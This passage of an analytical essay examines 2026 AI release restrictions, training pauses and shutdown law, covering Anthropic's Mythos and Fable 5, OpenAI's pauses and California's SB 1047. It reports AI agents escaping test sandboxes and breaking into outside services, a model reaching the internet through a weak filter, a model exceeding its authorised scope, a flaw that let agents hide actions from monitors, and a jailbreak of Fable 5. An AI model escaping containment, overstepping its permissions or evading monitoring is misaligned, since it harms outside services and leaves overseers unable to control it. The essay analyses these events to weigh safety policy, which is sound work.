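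Classifiers may well be mediocre, because people disagree about what counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, his rating matched the draft for only 51%, and where the two differed, his was usually stricter. He approved most of the suggestions in batches, and one suggestion rated a browser search tool as having no effect although it can write a file. Many of the differences came from unclear definitions, so the result doesn't show that half of the ratings were wrong. But ratings this inconsistent are a poor basis for letting an agent act alone.

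The right label can also depend on details that the action's name doesn't include. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox could restore text from a plain text box but Safari could not, and none of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy someone's draft or do no harm.

Competition could make the labels worse. Tool makers can attach hints about whether a tool is destructive, and a tool that triggers fewer approval prompts is more convenient and so easier to sell. Waghmare and Sufi compared such hints with their own ratings for 481 tools, and the two differed on whether to ask for approval in 61 cases. In 20 of these, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the ratings required approval. Nothing suggests that the makers did this deliberately, but a company that relies on their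 hints should check them.

A cautious system, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, treats any unrecognised action as irreversible. This leads to more prompts, which brings back some of the fatigue. Another option is to make fewer actions irreversible. A cloud provider that keeps deleted data for 48 hours protects its customers even if the agent, the label and the reviewer are all wrong. It must pay for two more days of storage, and it needs an exception for data that a customer must erase at once, such as personal records published by mistake. An agent should not be able to use that exception without a human's approval.

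## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5: a delayed release and a forced suspension

A developer can also limit irreversible harm by choosing who gets a system first. In early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. It launched a public version, Claude Fable 5, in June. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

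| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic widens the programme | About 150 more, once they meet its conditions |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | Nobody |
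| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for some users | A set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public (Fable 5) and those organisations (Mythos 5) |

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic's security team found that Mythos could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if told to, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could look for such flaws and repair them before criminals could use them to break in.

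The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026).

In April Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. In a passage that Willison quotes, it said it first needed better safeguards and would test them on an upcoming, less dangerous Opus model. This partly avoids the problem in Gans's model, where people learn about a harm only by using the system, because Anthropic could learn how its safeguards worked in ordinary use without releasing Mythos itself to the public.

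Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests that might help a cyberattack and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. VKTR reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has fewer such restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic began selling a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. That is quick, though Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. The company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which made an early release safer but annoyed users.

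Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that, despite the restricted release, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A company that hosts a model can at least cut off unauthorised users once it notices them.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

On 21 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X to criticism of the company from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of the delay. He said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

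Amodei's claim about the sacrifice is plausible. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* reports that in November, when he explained a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, he said leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A four-month wait can use up a lead of that size. But he was defending his company's safety record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and some of the four months would have gone on ordinary testing anyway.

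The size of the lead is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April, and Epoch AI notes that some people consider it on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports the writer Ramez Naam's claim that Mythos moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead on a general index of capability. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that Naam's analysis is meaningful.

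If GPT-5.5 was roughly equal to Mythos, a public launch of Mythos in February would have given Anthropic about two months without a comparable competitor. From April to June, Anthropic would have had a rival but would still have been selling its best model. This estimate is an upper limit on the loss, because Anthropic could hardly have launched the model as soon as it existed.

Anthropic's business grew quickly in the meantime. Bloomberg reported in April that the company could barely keep up with demand for its existing products. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

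This growth doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. Growth compares revenue with earlier revenue, while the cost of a delay is measured against what the company would have earned without it. Suppose monthly revenue rises from 100 to 200 during the delay but would have reached 220 with Mythos on sale. Revenue has doubled, but the delay is still costing the company 20 a month. Some of that loss may continue after the launch if customers who chose a competitor in April don't come back. The valuation doesn't show that the delay cost nothing either, since by May investors knew about Mythos and could count on future sales.

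The cost may also have been smaller than Amodei implies. Mythos is expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. If it also needs twice the computing power, Anthropic would earn the same from each hour of computing with either model, so launching the larger one early would add little revenue. Keeping Mythos private also made it harder for Chinese companies to train their own models on its answers, which Bloomberg mentions as another commercial motive.

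Anthropic's staff could also use Mythos during the delay. The company claimed publicly that the model had made them about four times as productive, though Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds it unclear what the figure means. Even if the true gain was much smaller, the delay held back Anthropic's sales more than its research.

An earlier delay seems to have cost Anthropic more. It had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid starting a race. Amodei says in NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* that this was "very commercially expensive" and probably gave away the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic had no product to sell during that delay, whereas in 2026 it could keep selling Opus, so it risked losing some sales but not its whole place in the market.

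### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, the department cited national security and told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

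Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it cut off all customers, Americans included. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order. Most of what is known about its contents therefore comes from Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order.

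Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team took this to the White House. Officials feared that users could get round Fable 5's protections. Anthropic replied the same day that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

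Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledging that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

If Anthropic is right, the suspension did little to stop anyone from using this method, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. It also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its competitors could keep selling models with the same ability. But Anthropic ran the tests behind this claim itself, and it had a commercial interest in resuming sales. The government may also have worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. That could justify suspending the model for a few days while experts checked. It is a weaker reason for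 a suspension of more than two weeks, unless the checks found something that neither side has disclosed.

### How access returned

The administration presented the ban as temporary. David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic could release it to "certain trusted partners", but his letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. This order makes sense if the main worry was who might use the model, because the government could approve a short list of organisations but couldn't vet the public.

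The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

As one of its concessions, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, it is uncertain how much safety Anthropic gained by accepting more false alarms.

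Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the lifting of the controls to such commitments. Anthropic says the commitments partly continue existing work, so not all of them resulted from the suspension.

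### What customers lost

Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge for 14 days, until 22 June, but subscribers got about three of those days. When the model returned, Anthropic let them spend up to half of their usual allowance on it for another week. Developers who had moved their work to Fable 5 had to go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It did not publish how many people had used the model or how much work they lost, so outsiders cannot calculate the total loss. Customers had the model for only three days, which was little time to become dependent on it as some ChatGPT users had on GPT-4o, so each probably lost little.

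If the same order had come a year later, it could have done much more damage, because more customers would have relied on Fable 5. A customer's fallback model should preferably come from another developer, in case the next order covers all of one developer's models.

### What remains after the switch-off

Anthropic could comply within hours because, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it had kept control of the models. But ending access did not take back anything users had already obtained. The code Fable 5 had written stayed in customers' products. Someone who had used the model on Wednesday to find a way into a company's network could still use that way in the following week, and anyone who had saved the model's answers could still train another model on them.

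The benefits also remained after Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They still knew about these flaws, and any repairs they had made continued to protect their users.

Anthropic had taken one precaution that helps with harm already done. It required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Conversations from the first three days would therefore still have been on file when the model returned. Such records can help a company identify an attacker and warn the victim. Anthropic says the rule has real drawbacks for customers, some of whom presumably don't want a supplier to store their confidential work.

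The suspension was also much broader than the order required. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic could comply quickly only by cutting off everyone. A developer that had already verified its business customers could have kept some of them connected. The government could also have asked for a narrower measure. Fable 5 already sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could probably have extended that rerouting to all cybersecurity work within days while leaving the model available for everything else. California's DMV did something similar when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue.

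### Early access for some

The main argument for a restricted release is that it gives defenders time. In October, Anthropic said Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Because Z.ai held back the weights until the end of August, Glasswing's first partners had nearly five months to look for flaws before anyone could download a model of similar ability. In April, Willison, who had no access, called the restricted release a reasonable trade-off.

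The value of the delay depends on how many flaws the partners fixed and how many users installed the fixes, but the figure of 10,000 counts only flaws discovered. Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the precaution, because defenders had already been working for some weeks and a serious attack can take months to prepare or be discovered.

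Restricted access also favours those who get it. Tech Jacks Solutions objects that Glasswing's members compete commercially, and a large bank that can search its systems for flaws with Mythos has an advantage over a small one that can't. The small bank still benefits when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs software that everybody uses. But it gets no help with programs that only it runs, and may have fewer experts to check them by hand. Unequal access therefore most harms organisations that depend on their own private software.

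Anthropic has gradually opened the programme. It added about 150 organisations in June, and in October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. But the organisations that Anthropic had chosen still got the earliest and most valuable months of access.

A restricted release also makes the developer's claims harder to check. Early reports about Mythos came mostly from Anthropic and its partners. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's warnings about its technology tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove anyone planned it. Giving independent researchers early access, with permission to publish what they find, would reduce some of this suspicion without weakening security much.

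Handing the decision to a government department doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that uses such tools may want to limit other people's access for reasons that have little to do with public safety.

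Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The June order fell short of this. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern and officials gave their evidence only verbally. By contrast, when the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it told the company how to apply to get them back.

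Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' method would score very low on the first measure.

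Such a scale could make a suspension easier to justify or to challenge, but companies that sell the models shouldn't be the only ones to set or apply it. One solution would be to let the government suspend a model immediately, but have the order lapse after a week or two unless officials publish a score based on their own tests. The officials could leave out the details an attacker would need.

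## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what slowing down cost

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos after it had built the model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed the training of new models. A reversibility requirement normally applies once a company deploys a system, but a model that can run code and reach the internet can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

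### What OpenAI stopped

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon restored limited access, then cleared the remaining runs one by one |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training resumed under tighter security and wider monitoring |
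| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both resumed after repairs |
| From 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved it |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model attempts tasks and the training system rewards good results. (The restart date of 28 August comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.)

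The breach was only one reason for the August measures. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. At that level, a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached this threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

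The September pause followed a smaller incident. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a model in training exploited a weak internet filter to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Eight days later, OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

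### Conditions for starting again

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what the company now requires of its training runs, including conditions on whether staff can stop them. Monitoring programs inspect the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after they detect something worrying. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors first detect a problem.

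Other conditions concern the model's behaviour. OpenAI wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model is *aligned*, meaning that it acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. The company held back its largest training run while it trained smaller models, studied their behaviour and checked its safeguards.

Staff can run a timed drill to test whether they can stop a run. Alignment is harder to test, and OpenAI did not specify in its August announcement how much evidence would be enough. That left the decision to restart the largest run to the company's own judgement.

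The incident on 20 September showed that a working alert does not guarantee a shutdown. Exame reports that monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented that particular access.

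Stopping a model within 30 minutes would still be too slow to prevent some harm. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. The limit works only if the model can't do much damage in the meantime, which is why OpenAI also requires stronger isolation between its training runs and the internet.

Monitoring can also fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier that year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

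### What the pauses cost OpenAI

The clearest figure is for monitoring, which uses computing power equal to about 20% of the *inference* (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights) that OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitors half of its inference, monitoring adds 10% to the computing power used for all inference. If it monitors a tenth, monitoring adds 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not published the share it monitors. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. Unlike a pause, monitoring is an ongoing expense.

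Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is tiny for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. OpenAI also refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work but gives no figures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, when OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further. Over the following week, computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

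These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the runs OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI lost time on Astra but kept its computers busy with other work. Restricting one model therefore hurts the company much less than leaving its hardware idle would. It also slows the company's progress less than the word "pause" suggests, since researchers can use the same machines to improve something else.

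OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after disclosing the August pause, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Altman had said the pause would affect later releases, so any commercial loss would mostly come later.

Reported revenue is a poor measure of the cost of the pauses, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. The Business Times put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year in August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. If both figures are right, sales grew quickly despite the pauses.

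Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more than either training pause, because the company had planned to sell the model within weeks. Its competitor Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the sales it lost, and any estimate would depend on how much better GPT-6.1 was than the model customers could already buy.

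### What OpenAI learned in 11 days

OpenAI used the September pause to look for other ways agents could escape its research systems. It had teams of agents try, and researchers gave them code and hints. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the settings of OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape from their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

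One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. An attacker could have exploited it to run code on other organisations' systems, so the search also helped people outside OpenAI.

In the economic models, waiting is worthwhile only if it produces information that can change a decision. OpenAI's 11-day pause produced such information, because the company found routes out and closed them before training resumed. It also reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is limited reassurance, since OpenAI admits that future models may find other gaps.

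### Anthropic's delay

The Next Web reports that a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By September its chief executive had changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

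Amodei announced Anthropic's response on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that, but until then he wants to slow down enough to steer.

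The largest step was Anthropic's delay of *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. The company moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could last longer if Amodei is dissatisfied with progress by January.

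Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Theft matters for reversibility because a company cannot recall stolen weights, just as it cannot recall published ones.

Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The hold did not withdraw anything customers already had. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

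Slowing down also took staff away from model development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work indefinitely, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Engineers who are looking for security flaws can't also make the next Claude more capable, so the moves could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but that figure doesn't show how many of them could have led to a theft.

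The delay also does not halt all work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors, among the risk factors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. The company said it had "recently" put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. In November Amodei presented the same delay as evidence of Anthropic's higher standards. The two accounts are compatible, and the prospectus makes the delay more credible because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

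### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic's other measure concerns *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks current models can't do this but near-future models might.

For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study a new model first.

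Suppose a new model has a subtle fault and writes part of the training software for its successor. If researchers find the fault during the wait, they have one model to repair, but if they find it afterwards, they must also check the successor and perhaps retrain it. Like the speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the wait slows a step that may be hard to reverse.

During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so the wait delays the next generation by less than its own length. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and would last longer than the wait in any case, then

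delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/k).

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 72 days |

A company loses little by waiting while each new model speeds up research only slightly. It loses most when self-improvement is fast, which is also when people have the least time to notice a fault. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four model generations a year, however fast its models worked. With a 14-day wait it could complete 26, so the wait would hardly slow rapid self-improvement.

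Anthropic's version therefore tries out the procedure more than it limits speed. Two weeks can still be useful if people spend them testing, as OpenAI's 11 days in September showed, but that is too short to find a fault that appears only after months of use.

Commenting on the August pause, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay, The Next Web reports. A fixed delay is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to check the date. But it holds back a safe model for as long as a dangerous one, and may release the dangerous one too soon. Amodei's proposal partly addresses the risk of early release by letting an agency extend the delay. He also proposes that authorities be able to block models above certain capability levels if their safeguards don't match, though he doesn't suggest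 specific levels.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November. The rise is only weak evidence that investors thought caution would cost the company nothing, or even be profitable.

Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay in October. Tech Trenches also points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote, and other investors could buy earlier in the day in anticipation.

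The essay also contained good commercial news, in a passage about how Claude had sped up Anthropic's development of its own software. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day after investors noticed the passage. Some people may have bought Anthropic's shares because of it.

The share price was already unstable, so one morning's rise is not enough to isolate the effect of a six-week delay. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter, relays a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below their $83 issue price the week before Amodei's essay and stood at $98.85 on the morning of the essay, up about 8%. They must therefore have recovered to about $91.50 before he published it.

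Any loss from the delay should appear when Anthropic's next model reaches customers later than it otherwise would have. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the leading American developers are. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it. Anthropic would probably lose a smaller share of its customers, because many would not switch as soon as a rival caught up.

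Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion from its share sale 11 days earlier. The same six-week delay would cost a company far more if it needed a new model to pay next quarter's bills.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and reports Google's claim that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases show the pressure on Anthropic but don't measure what it lost by delaying, because a model whose pretraining was due to start in November could not have competed with Gemini that month.

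### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes asks whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

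Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third, RogerDearnaley, says that moving researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. Both replies are reasonable, and together with the prospectus they make it likely that Anthropic did delay something. They don't establish how long the delay lasted or how much research continued during it.

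An outside evaluator who could see how Anthropic allocates its chips could confirm that no pretraining run for a frontier model had begun before January, because such a run occupies many chips for a long time. The 14-day rule would be harder to check. If an engineer uses the new model to fix a training program and describes the work as safety research, the records may not show whether she broke the rule.

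Both companies have promised to give *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within the company, access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not given the evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports and audits would achieve much unless someone could act on a bad result. Amodei's plan would give regulators that power, letting them block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model.

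### Who gains if everyone must slow down

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, fears that such rules would help the companies that propose them. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that large developers can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He adds that the plan depends on a regulator, and nobody has made sure that the regulator itself will act properly.

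Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up like Argil would be exempt. But a new company that tried to reach the frontier would have to pay for audits, monitoring and secure computers before it had the revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI, which would favour the established companies.

The waiting period could instead give followers time to catch up. It would apply to a model much more capable than its predecessors, so it would mostly restrain whoever was ahead. Le Pogam's objection is therefore stronger against the fixed costs of compliance than against the wait itself.

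It is harder to say whether foreign competitors would slow down. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the law required a 90-day wait, each new model doubled the speed of research, and American companies trained two such models a year. By the formula above, they would lose 90 days a year, or half of a six-month lead. If each model made research only 1.2 times as fast, they would lose 30 days a year.

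This assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down. Amodei wants to combine the rules with limits on chip exports to China and on its remote use of foreign data centres, which would slow Chinese developers too. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier forward by itself. If he is right, the United States could wait like this several times without losing its lead, but nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to know how many.

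### Proposals for slowing down together

OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web. The letter addresses the main weakness of a pause by one company, the risk of being overtaken, but does not commit either company to a particular delay. In August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries".

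On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed what UA.News describes as flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei's wait instead restricts how soon companies can use one model to build the next.

If a system above some level of ability could prevent people from switching it off, a limit on ability could protect people when a waiting period could not, because it might already be too late to study the system after training. But regulators would need to measure that level in advance, and models sometimes turn out to be more capable than their developers expected. Regulators could raise a flexible limit as safety research improved, but companies might then plan for a softer limit, the problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is meant to avoid.

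Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Anthropic describes its own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so it can still shorten or drop the 14-day wait if a competitor pulls ahead.

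## Shutdown and recall in law: California and the European Union

A legal duty is harder to escape than a voluntary measure such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets the European Commission (the EU's executive) ask a company to withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

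The ability to stop a model is worth little if nobody uses it, and an order to stop is worth little if the developer can't carry it out. In the two-period example (+10 a period if the system is safe, −30 if it is harmful, with a probability of safety of 0.8), irreversible deployment is worth 4 and reversible deployment 10. If q is the probability that a harmful system really does stop after the first period, deployment is worth

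4 + 6q.

That is more than the 8 from waiting only if q is above two thirds. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the developer has a working off switch and, if it does, a 0.8 probability that someone orders its use in time. Both probabilities look fairly high, but q is their product, 0.64, so waiting is slightly better.

### The off switch in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model.

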